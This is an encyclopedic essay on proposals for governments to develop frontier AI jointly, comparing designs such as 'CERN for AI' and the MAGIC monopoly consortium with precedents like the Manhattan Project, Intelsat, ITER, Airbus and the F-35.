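# Multinational Consortia to Develop Frontier AI Jointly

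## What a joint AI project is and how it differs from a regulatory agreement

A multinational AI consortium is an organisation in which several governments build advanced artificial intelligence together. Companies, most of them American or Chinese, now build the most capable systems, and each answers mainly to its home government. Proposals for a consortium would put some or all of that work under shared government control. Some advocates want to prevent a catastrophe, while others want Europe to depend less on American technology.

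### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that frontier models from a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

A developer produces a model in a training run, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on its training material. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model or alter it, for instance to remove its safeguards. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model, usually measured in chips or chip-hours. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses "frontier" only for training runs larger than every earlier one, so a project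 that only matched existing models would not qualify. Many proposals concern a later goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do.

Most of the money for a model is spent before anyone uses it. The chips, electricity, salaries and failed experiments cost the same whether one country or twenty will use the result. Running the model for more users costs more, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. States that pool their money can therefore split the development cost, and each still gets the whole model. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, a plan for Europe from a Brussels think tank, budgets €30–35 billion over three years for competitive computing infrastructure. Split evenly among ten countries, that would be €1–1.2 billion each per year.

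The argument appeals most to middle powers, which have substantial AI talent, money or supply-chain strength but cannot stay at the frontier alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which calls them "bridge powers", estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, with the rest split among all other countries, including China.

High fixed costs are a reason to share the expense of frontier AI, but a state can do that without building anything, by buying access from a company as millions of other customers do. It can also wait for prices to fall. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a patient government could have today's capability later for a fraction of the price. These options don't work for a government that needs the newest capability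 immediately, or that fears a supplier will cut it off or release something dangerous. The case for joint development therefore rests mostly on control, which most states could afford only by working together.

### The definition and its neighbours

A joint project is an organisation through which several states fund and oversee the development of frontier AI and share the results. Funding can be money, chips, electricity or staff. Oversight means a say in what to train, which safety tests a model must pass and whether to release it. Sharing means a right to use the models or to receive part of the income from them. An institution that lacks one of these elements may still be useful, but it faces different problems.

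The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an example of a shared computing centre, is a public-private consortium whose members pool supercomputing resources. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) studied it as a resource for AI research. Research teams apply for time on the machines and keep their own results, so the members never have to agree on what a powerful model should do or who may have it.

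A joint safety-research institute has a shared staff and research programme, but it studies models more than it builds them. This makes it cheaper and politically easier to set up, but also dependent on companies for access to the systems it is supposed to study.

A regulatory club is a group of states that agree on rules, testing or inspection for AI but do not develop it together. Developers remain in companies or national programmes, so the club needs ways to find out what they are doing and make them comply. Belfield treats an American-led development partnership separately from domestic regulation and from AI counterparts of the nuclear inspection agency (the IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but sees access to advanced chips as a key incentive to take part in any of them.

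In a joint project, the overseers employ the engineers, or at least direct them, and can inspect a training run while it is happening. They also hold valuable model weights, which a member might take by seizing the project's data centre. A member that leaves a regulatory agreement has no shared weights to take. Much of the disagreement over which arrangement is safer starts from this difference.

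States can combine a joint project with a regulatory agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a design in which one facility would carry out all frontier training runs and a separate monitoring body would supervise how the facility shares the resulting models. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could accumulate large amounts of compute.

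### An early classification

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI at the time, were the first to classify these institutions in detail. They started with eight functions that might need to be performed internationally. Four concern research and diffusion: safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They then grouped the functions into four institutional models.

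A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps check compliance. Its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IAEA. It is the closest of the four to a regulatory club, although Ho and colleagues thought its rules might need to apply to every country. They expected like-minded states to form "governance clubs" anyway, and warned that a small club can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models to work on reducing risks. However, companies might withhold that access, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most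 useful.

The remaining model, the Frontier AI Collaborative, is the one that might build frontier systems. It would be a partnership of governments and companies to get advanced AI to countries that lack it. Ho and colleagues left open whether it would develop models or acquire them. It would be a joint project if it trained its own models under its members' oversight, but a purchasing group if it negotiated bulk contracts with existing developers, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with drug companies. Either version would face a dilemma, because its purpose is to spread access to a technology that becomes more dangerous as it spreads.

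The paper also rates each function against four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and managing geopolitical risk. Developing frontier AI jointly gets three ratings of "maybe" and one of "no". Setting standards gets a "yes" for safe development, and monitoring gets a "yes" for managing geopolitical risk. The ratings are the judgements of a dozen experts in 2023, not measurements, but they are a fair record that the burden of proof lay with joint development when the debate began.

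### The label "CERN for AI"

Most public discussion of joint projects refers to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. According to the GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a summit there in 2017. People have since used the phrase to mean several incompatible things.

The Simon Institute, a Geneva policy organisation, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports four meanings from that catalogue:

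- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories
- an international institute that tests models for safety
- a way to secure competitive computing capacity for Europe
- a joint project to build frontier models

The post's author wrote the comment containing this summary with the AI model Claude, so its exact wording deserves some caution, but its general point is easy to confirm from the proposals themselves. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* sets out the publicly owned infrastructure and research that this network of European laboratories has wanted since 2018. Marcus moved towards safety in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*, which sets the original idea beside a call for a neutral international agency to look for both technical and governance solutions. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a single civilian development effort that pools the resources of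 many countries and companies. The mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, wants scientists to organise an institutional response after OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

Only some of the proposals called a "CERN for AI" are joint projects, so support for the label is weak evidence of support for any one design. For example, a minister who endorses a "CERN for AI" to get more European data centres has not endorsed an international body that controls the development of AGI.

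The best-known advocate of a CERN for AI is probably Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked him whether he would favour a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. Hassabis answered "I think so", and repeated his old wish for an international equivalent of CERN where the world's best minds would take the final steps to AGI together, with philosophers, economists and social scientists involved. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be useless without worldwide agreement on some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Wright commented that Hassabis risks little by making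 the offer, because nobody expects all the competitors to accept.

Hassabis had earlier spoken of a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research, and has separately called for an equivalent of the IAEA. Safety research, joint work on the last steps to AGI, and inspection are jobs for three different institutions. The Davos answer shows that the head of a leading laboratory would like more cooperation as AGI gets close, but it leaves open who would own the result and whether Google would hand over its models.

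### Questions that separate the designs

Five questions sort the proposals better than their names do.

The first question is who can join, because membership shapes the rest. A project may admit any state, only allies of the United States, or only countries outside the two leading powers, and it may reserve special voting rights for the states that founded it. The second question is exclusivity, or whether anyone else may still train frontier models. A joint project whose members also ban frontier training everywhere else is a monopoly project. *We can prevent AI disaster* describes one such project, the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), under which independent pursuit of AGI would be illegal. The other three questions are who owns the weights and the income, how secret the work is, and whether civil servants or companies do it.

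Three earlier projects serve as shorthand for different ways to design a joint AI project. CERN is a laboratory that European states founded in 1954 for fundamental physics. The Manhattan Project was the American-led wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Intelsat was the international consortium that ran a global network of communications satellites. Forethought, a research organisation, uses Intelsat as the model for treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project.

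| | CERN-like | Manhattan-like | Intelsat-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Many states, under a treaty | One state, perhaps with close partners | A founding group, then other states that buy in |
| Frontier training by others | Usually allowed | Continues abroad; the aim is to finish first | Usually allowed; members may agree not to compete |
| Owner of the results | The public, through open publication | The leading government | The members, in proportion to their shares |
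| Secrecy | Low | Very high | Commercial confidentiality |
| Who does the work | A public scientific organisation | The state and its contractors | A company-like body, with private suppliers |

Real proposals rarely fit a single category. MAGIC's advocates compare it to CERN, but CERN has no power to stop anyone else from doing physics. Proposals also differ from the CERN model on the role of companies. The Science Business article *The European Commission is playing with words* relays a list of attributes behind CERN's success, including a founding treaty, purely public funding and independence from industry, whereas Brundage's version would bring in companies' resources. A "CERN for AI" that trained frontier models could also hardly publish everything it made, since publishing the weights would give the model to every government and criminal group. Such a project would copy CERN's membership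 and finances but give up its openness, which is much of CERN's value to physicists.

### Two borderline cases

A company owned by several governments can be a joint project. Intelsat-like designs are meant to work roughly like this, and a definition that excluded companies would leave out one of the main proposals. Whether a company qualifies depends on the rights that come with the governments' shares. If three governments each own a third of an AI company, appoint its board, can block a training run or a release, and have a right to use the models, they fund, oversee and share in the work, so the company is a joint project. Governments whose investment funds hold small stakes and collect dividends are only shareholders. A company can also gain or lose its status as a joint project without changing owners. It could lose it, for example, if the governments sign away their vetoes to attract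 private capital.

The other case is a national project that gives allies access to its models. Such a project might fit the loose description in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which concerns AGI development through "an international collaboration between governments". It fails the stricter definition because the allies do not oversee the project, and the host can change the terms when its government changes. An ally that supplies electricity, chip-making equipment or money in return for guaranteed access has a good bargaining position and a supply contract, but these do not make the project joint. It becomes joint when the allies gain a vote on training and release that the host cannot lawfully override.

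## What earlier joint projects show

Governments have often shared the cost of a technology that none of them wanted to build alone. The cases that AI proposals cite differ most in the military value of the product. At CERN, where that value was close to nil, the members got equal votes and open results. In the atomic bomb project and the F-35 fighter programme the United States kept the last word, and in both it later cut off a partner. The partners' power over the largest contributor varied accordingly:

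| Project | Largest contributor | Could its partners overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, from 1943 | United States: half the committee seats, most of the cost | No |
| CERN | Germany: about a fifth of the budget, one vote among some 25 | Yes |
| Intelsat, 1964 rules | United States: 61% of investment and votes | No, but it needed some of their votes |
| Intelsat, 1973 rules | United States: at most 40% of the votes | Yes |
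| ITER, a fusion reactor | European Union: about 45% of construction | Only on lesser matters |
| Airbus, in 1979 | France and West Germany: 37.9% each | Neither held a majority |
| F-35 fighter | United States: almost nine-tenths of early development money | No |

### The wartime atomic partnership

Britain began the war ahead in atomic research. In October 1941 President Roosevelt offered Churchill a jointly run project, but the British doubted American security and did not take up the offer. Within a year the American programme had overtaken theirs. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that it should propose a merger while it still had something to contribute. By then Roosevelt's science advisers thought the Americans could manage alone. The Americans restricted what they told the British, the British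 stopped sending scientists, and the Americans then stopped telling them anything. British officials estimated that a programme of their own would need some 20,000 workers and would probably finish too late to affect the war in Europe.

Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec on 19 August 1943 to resume cooperation on the atomic bomb. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, barred each country from using the bomb against the other. Each also needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to third parties. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, made up of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian, would agree the programme and allocate scarce materials. Canada had a seat although it did not sign the agreement.

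The agreement set three levels of information exchange. Committee members and their technical advisers could share everything. Scientists could share freely with others working on the same part of the problem. For the design and operation of large plants, the committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing information. Britain therefore had fuller access to the science than to the engineering. The agreement also let the American president set the terms on which Britain would share in any post-war commercial benefits, because the United States was paying most of the cost.

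The partnership worked as a way to build a bomb quickly. British scientists joined the American laboratories, and four of them led groups at Los Alamos. Britain formally agreed in July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan, as the consent clause required. But General Groves, who ran the project, used the vaguer clauses to deny the British access to what he thought they did not need. The Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, for example, got data from American research reactors but none from the plants that made plutonium.

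The US Congress did not learn of the secret agreement until May 1947, although a Soviet spy had reported its terms to Moscow on 4 September 1943, sixteen days after the signing.

The partnership broke up over what the Americans had promised for peacetime. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat, and in November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes the quarrel that followed. Prime Minister Attlee wanted help with plutonium reactors and argued that Britain had earned it by giving up its own work during the war. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that he had never meant to promise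 plant designs. American officials also objected that the United Nations Charter required members to register new treaties, so a revised agreement could not stay secret.

The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, barred the transfer of atomic information to any foreign country. British scientists lost access even to papers they had written. Senator McMahon, the Act's sponsor, later told Churchill that there would have been no Act if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement. He may have been right, but Britain, the junior partner, had relied on a president's promise that Congress did not know about.

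Britain's remaining leverage was uranium. Under an interim deal of July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and, as Arneson recounts, stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947 largely to get that ore. The resulting arrangement of January 1948 gave the United States most of the supply and replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain also lost its veto over the bomb's use. In return the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their law allowed. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, relying heavily on what its scientists had learned in America. Congress relaxed the law for close allies in 1958.

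### The plan for an international atomic authority

While Congress was preparing to shut Britain out, American officials were drafting a plan to hand atomic energy to the United Nations. The plan is the closest precedent for a monopoly project. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson finished it in March 1946, with advice from a panel chaired by David Lilienthal and guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

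The panel did not believe that inspection alone could work. If nations could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge what each mine was for, whereas any national mine would be a violation if only an international body could own uranium. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the same activities were "far less dangerous" when carried out by an organisation that acted for all nations than by competing nations. The panel therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the ore, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on explosives. Nations would keep the rest of the research and the safer power reactors, under licence.

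Two features of the design still come up in discussions of joint projects. The authority was to do research as well as enforce rules. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no state would gain a large advantage. The weak point was technical. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that the plan relied on supplying nations with "denatured" fuel that could not be used in a bomb, which physicists then wrongly thought possible.

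Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it before presenting it on 14 June 1946. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He also wanted Soviet uranium resources surveyed first, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, since the United States could have stopped halfway after giving up very little. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban first, all bombs destroyed within three months, and controls afterwards. His plan kept the veto and left each state to punish its own violators.

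Moscow had several reasons to refuse Baruch's version. Most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in the United Nations. The opening survey would have exposed Soviet resources before Moscow got anything in return. Above all, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals in November 1946, after the Americans attacked the proposals for leaving it out. The change made the Soviet position look more reasonable, but Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

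The UN's atomic commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none on 30 December, as Kihss (1946) reported for the *New York Herald Tribune*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the result meaningless.

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the failure. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda. The episode is therefore poor evidence that an international monopoly over a dangerous technology can never work. It does show why a rival would reject an offer that requires it to open up first and lets the leader disarm last. It also shows that a government with a monopoly can adopt an official policy of giving it up, which few people would have predicted in 1944.

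### CERN

CERN's rules are nearly the opposite of the Quebec Agreement's. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. The convention excludes work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Members contribute according to national income and recalculate their shares every three years, but each state has one vote on the governing Council however much it pays. Stix (2021) suggested CERN as a model for large-scale European research on AI.

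Large contributors can accept equal votes because being outvoted does them little harm. A state that loses a vote at CERN may have to pay for a machine it did not want, but no rival learns a secret as a result. National interests have still caused disputes. In 1968 Britain refused to help pay for the next big accelerator, and several other governments wanted it on their own territory. The members, including Britain, agreed on it in 1971, after the designers moved it next to the existing laboratory at Geneva.

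Leaving CERN is easy and does the project little harm. Yugoslavia left in 1961 over the cost, and Spain left in 1969 and came back in 1983. Neither could take anything valuable away, since the results were already public and the accelerator stayed where it was. CERN does limit its openness, though. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status, and in 2024 it let the cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse.

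CERN's scientific record is excellent. Its physicists found the W and Z particles in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012, and Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there. CERN has also been slow. Its Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and the first collisions came fifteen years later.

### Intelsat

In the early 1960s, the United States had the rockets and satellites to start a global communications network, but foreign governments controlled the ground stations and telephone systems needed to connect calls abroad. This gave them bargaining power and led to a consortium, whose founding agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964.

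The founding agreement set quotas for 19 countries. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. A member's quota determined how much it invested and how many votes it had. Important decisions needed a total at least 12.5 points above the largest member's votes, so the United States had to win over partners to pass them. The other members together held only 39% and could never outvote it. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962, held the American share and managed the system.

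The founders called these terms interim and set a date for reopening them. New members would dilute everyone's quota, but the American share could not fall below 50.6%. The permanent agreements, which took effect in February 1973, removed that floor. They tied each member's investment to its use of the network, capped any one member's votes on the board at 40%, and created an assembly in which every state had one vote. As traffic elsewhere grew, the American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s.

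Dominant states rarely give up their majority voluntarily. The United States probably did so because it gained as the network grew. Each new member meant more calls, and American firms built most of the satellites. The partners shared in the service but learned little about building the satellites, which annoyed the Europeans.

Members also had to consult Intelsat before setting up a rival international system that might cause it serious economic harm. When France and West Germany needed an American rocket for their Symphonie satellites, the United States agreed to launch them only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. The French cited the episode in arguing for a European rocket, which became Ariane. The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and founded its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

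Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached global coverage in July 1969. Its more than 140 member states turned it into a private company in 2001. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies Intelsat's investment-weighted voting to an AI project in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes.

### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the agreement to build it in November 2006. The European Union covers about 45% of the construction cost, and the other members cover about 9% each. Members must agree unanimously on major decisions, and their votes on other decisions are weighted by their contributions.

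About nine-tenths of members' contributions to the ITER fusion project are components instead of cash. Each government wanted its own industry to learn how to make the difficult parts, and all members have access to the resulting know-how. So six members made superconducting cable for one set of magnets, and Korean and European factories made sections of the same vacuum vessel. Some of those sections did not match closely enough to weld as planned. The repairs, along with cracks in cooling pipes, have delayed the project by years.

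In 2006 the members of ITER, the international fusion project, expected to start the machine in 2016 at a cost of about €5 billion. Under its July 2024 schedule, research operations begin in 2034 and the first experiments with real fusion fuel in 2039. Cost estimates exceed €20 billion, and nobody has an exact total because each member pays its own manufacturers.

The politics of ITER, the international fusion project, have gone better than the engineering. The United States left during the design phase in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. Europe and Japan disagreed over the site until 2005, when Japan accepted the European site in return for extra contracts and a fifth of the staff posts. No member has left since the agreement came into force. The agreement ruled out withdrawal for the first ten years, and a member that leaves after that still owes its share of construction. Russia kept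 delivering parts after 2022, including a 200-tonne magnet. Commercial fusion has seemed too distant for any member to gain much by leaving.

### Airbus

Airbus began as an attempt by European governments to save their aircraft industries from American competition. Britain, France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to develop a wide-body airliner. Britain pulled out in April 1969 because it doubted the aircraft would sell, but the British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed on and built the wings with German financial help.

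French and German companies founded the Airbus consortium in December 1970 with equal shares, and a Spanish firm soon took 4.2%. British Aerospace bought 20% in 1979, ten years after Britain had left the project. The governments owned several of the companies and lent them development money, to be repaid out of sales. Britain built the wings, Germany built much of the fuselage, and France built the cockpits and did the final assembly.

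The companies in the Airbus consortium were both its owners and its suppliers, which gave each a reason to charge the consortium too much and to hide its real costs from the others. They merged most of the business into a single company in 2000 and 2001. Even after the merger, engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse used incompatible versions of the same design software for the A380. The wiring did not fit, and the first delivery came almost two years late.

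Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time in 2003, 34 years after France and Germany launched its first model. It sold almost nothing for a period in the 1970s and might not have survived without government loans. Its history is good evidence that middle powers can catch up with an American industry, provided that they keep funding the effort for decades and the industry changes slowly enough.

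### The F-35

The F-35 is an American combat aircraft that eight allies helped to pay for. They joined in the early 2000s at one of three levels. Britain, the only top-level partner, contributed about $2 billion to development. Italy contributed about $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million. Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark each paid between roughly $110 million and $175 million. Partners at higher levels had more influence over the design and more staff in the programme office. Firms from every partner country could compete for contracts.

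Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers the F-35 a closer parallel to an allied AI project than CERN is, and gives the F-35's initial research cost as $400 billion. That is roughly what the Pentagon expected to pay to develop the aircraft and buy its whole fleet, with development making up less than a fifth of the total.

The partners in the F-35 programme got a first-rate aircraft but not control of its software. Britain threatened in 2006 to drop the aircraft unless it could operate and maintain it independently, then signed on after receiving assurances. In 2009 an American programme official confirmed that no partner would get the source code, so the partners cannot alter the aircraft by themselves.

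Belfield's list of partners leaves out Turkey, whose experience an American ally might want to study before joining such a project. In July 2019 Turkey received the first parts of a Russian S-400 air-defence system. Within a week the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 programme, arguing that Russia could use the system to learn the aircraft's weaknesses. Turkey had planned to buy about 100 of the aircraft and, by its own count, had already paid $1.4 billion. Its factories made more than 900 of the parts, and the Pentagon expected to spend over $500 million on finding other suppliers. A partner that makes components can be more expensive to expel, but the expense did not stop the United States from expelling Turkey.

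By its own standards the programme has succeeded, late and well over budget. Lockheed Martin has delivered more than a thousand aircraft.

### Where the analogies fail

None of these projects made something that was both commercially and militarily decisive. Belfield notes that CERN, ITER and the International Space Station had little dual use. Intelsat and Airbus were mainly businesses, and the F-35 is only a weapon. Frontier AI would need rules like Intelsat's for dividing income and rules like the Quebec Agreement's for guarding secrets. These conflict, because adding members and customers helps a business but makes secrets harder to keep. The Acheson-Lilienthal panel tried to avoid this conflict by separating dangerous activities from harmless ones. That separation is harder with a general-purpose model, because the same weights that help a company check its software for flaws can help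 an attacker find them.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead in AI, whereas states funded and controlled early nuclear technology. Companies also worked on several of the other projects, but governments had leverage over them as their main customer or lender. AI developers can raise money from other sources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* put American companies' expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at more than $300 billion, around 200 times CERN's annual budget.

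The speed of AI development is another difficulty, and the *Blueprint* concedes that an AI project modelled on its precedents would need significant changes to move fast enough. Only two of the earlier projects were quick. The atomic bomb was built less than two years after the Quebec Agreement, and Intelsat launched its first satellite within eight months of its founding. The United States had started both projects before the partners signed, and it stayed in charge. Projects whose partners negotiated before building anything took much longer.

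The biggest difference between an AI consortium and these earlier projects is that a member could copy the consortium's main product. British scientists went home in 1946 knowing a great deal about the bomb, but Britain still needed six years to build the plants and test one. Turkey could make hundreds of F-35 parts but could not build the whole aircraft. ITER's seven members stay together partly because a seventh of a fusion reactor is useless. But a member that copied an AI model's weights would have the whole model. Contracts on intellectual property would not help much, because AI developers rely more on trade secrets than on patents, as the *Blueprint* observes.

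Zaidi and Dafoe add that expanding a nuclear arsenal adds little value once a state can be sure of striking back, while AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. A leader in AI would therefore have less reason to slow down or share than the United States had in 1946. The need for chips gives some smaller states bargaining power, however. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, several of them in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Britain was in a similar position in 1947, when it held ore that the Americans wanted. It used the ore to get them to resume negotiations, and obtained limited exchange in nine areas.

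## A single international project with a monopoly on frontier training

The most ambitious design would give a single international project a monopoly on frontier training, much as the 1946 atomic plan would have put uranium under international control. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), describes the version that later writers have built on.

### How MAGIC would work

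MAGIC would have four features: it would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collectively supported.

Only MAGIC could train models above a set amount of compute. Member governments would order cloud companies, which rent chips to AI developers, to block any larger training run, and would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues think this needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run. But several of the largest developers now own their data centres, so governments would have to inspect those developers directly. In the longer term, members would keep a register of advanced chips and deny chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

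The suggested cap is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, could do that many in a month at 40% of their top speed. *Taking control* (Miotti 2025), a companion paper addressed to the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, adds a lower "danger threshold". Between this threshold and the cap, a company could train a model only after giving a regulator positive evidence that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Below the danger threshold, MAGIC would not restrict developers.

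The cap now looks very low. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times a model's active parameters (the weights it uses at each step) times the number of word fragments in its training material. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model publicly downloadable since December 2024, this gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the limit. Governments that adopted the 2023 figure today would outlaw the training of many models that nobody considers especially dangerous, while copies of existing ones would remain on hard drives around the world. Miotti would let MAGIC choose the starting level and revise it.

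MAGIC's main task would be to make AI safe, and only then to make it more powerful. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to match them with designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for such designs, and that safer systems would probably be less capable. They also warn that a technique that gets the same performance from a smaller opaque model could, if it leaked, make the largest existing models much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

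The facility would have no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks, and have their private lives monitored, and they could go to prison for revealing secrets. Non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left. The site should be politically neutral. The paper's example is Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

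A treaty would create the MAGIC consortium, perhaps with the United States and China as its champions, and would promise from the start that every other country could join. Members would share the benefits, which would come first from narrow systems for particular scientific problems, such as finding cancer treatments. General-purpose systems would follow if the consortium judged them safe enough, and members would divide the income fairly.

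### What its designers leave open

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. Their paper includes no voting rules or budget. They are undecided about having a single site, because a network of up to ten laboratories would allow more independent research but be harder to secure. They also accept that admitting every country conflicts with keeping secrets. Under their proposal, all members would join the ban and be promised a share of the benefits, but few would be let into the most advanced research, so most would be giving up frontier AI in return for that promise.

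The route to a treaty starts with national bans in the United States and a few other countries. In Miotti's timetable, one major country would cap training and build emergency controls, a second summit would consider a treaty after six months, and most of the major AI powers would sign within a year. By November 2024, no country had capped training compute or signed such a treaty.

### The argument for a monopoly

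The case for MAGIC rests on five premises:

1. AGI that nobody controls could cause a global catastrophe.
2. Inspecting a system after a developer has built it comes too late.
3. Competing developers cannot stop by themselves.
4. A single developer under international supervision can stop.
5. Governments can enforce a ban on everyone else.

Few people deny that uncontrolled AGI could be catastrophic, but estimates of the likelihood vary widely. Miotti cites a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of three leading AI companies, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. A sceptic can answer that such estimates are guesses, whereas the drawbacks of a worldwide ban are certain. The usual reply is that even a small chance of losing everything justifies great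 sacrifices. This is a good reason to act, but not necessarily to create a monopoly, since someone who puts the risk at 1% may find licensing and inspection sufficient. MAGIC makes most sense to people who put the risk much higher and expect milder measures to do little to reduce it.

On this argument, inspection may come too late because a model's abilities could increase quickly during training. Some abilities have also become known only after millions of people had used a model. Hausenloy and colleagues compare AI with biological weapons, which governments ban without waiting for someone to make them. But a regulator can demand evidence before training starts and tests at intervals during the run, as Miotti proposes for companies above the danger threshold. Defenders of a monopoly can reply that outside inspectors depend on the company for information and may not be able to stop a run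 in time. That is a fair objection to weak regulators, but a regulator with staff on site and the legal power to stop a run would offer most of what MAGIC does in this respect.

There is better evidence that developers cannot stop alone. Hassabis said at Davos that a pause by one company or one country would be useless. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Miotti says that early company safety policies let a developer abandon its own limits if it thought a competitor was behaving recklessly.

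However, this shows only that developers need a common rule, which they could follow without merging. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the non-profit forecasting group AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its plan for "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely". Supporters of a single project answer that one site is easier to watch than many. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise suggest that concentrating development in an international institution could be a relatively efficient way to keep it safe and secure. This is plausible for guarding and inspection, but less so for safety research, where Hausenloy and colleagues themselves expect a variety of groups to make faster progress.

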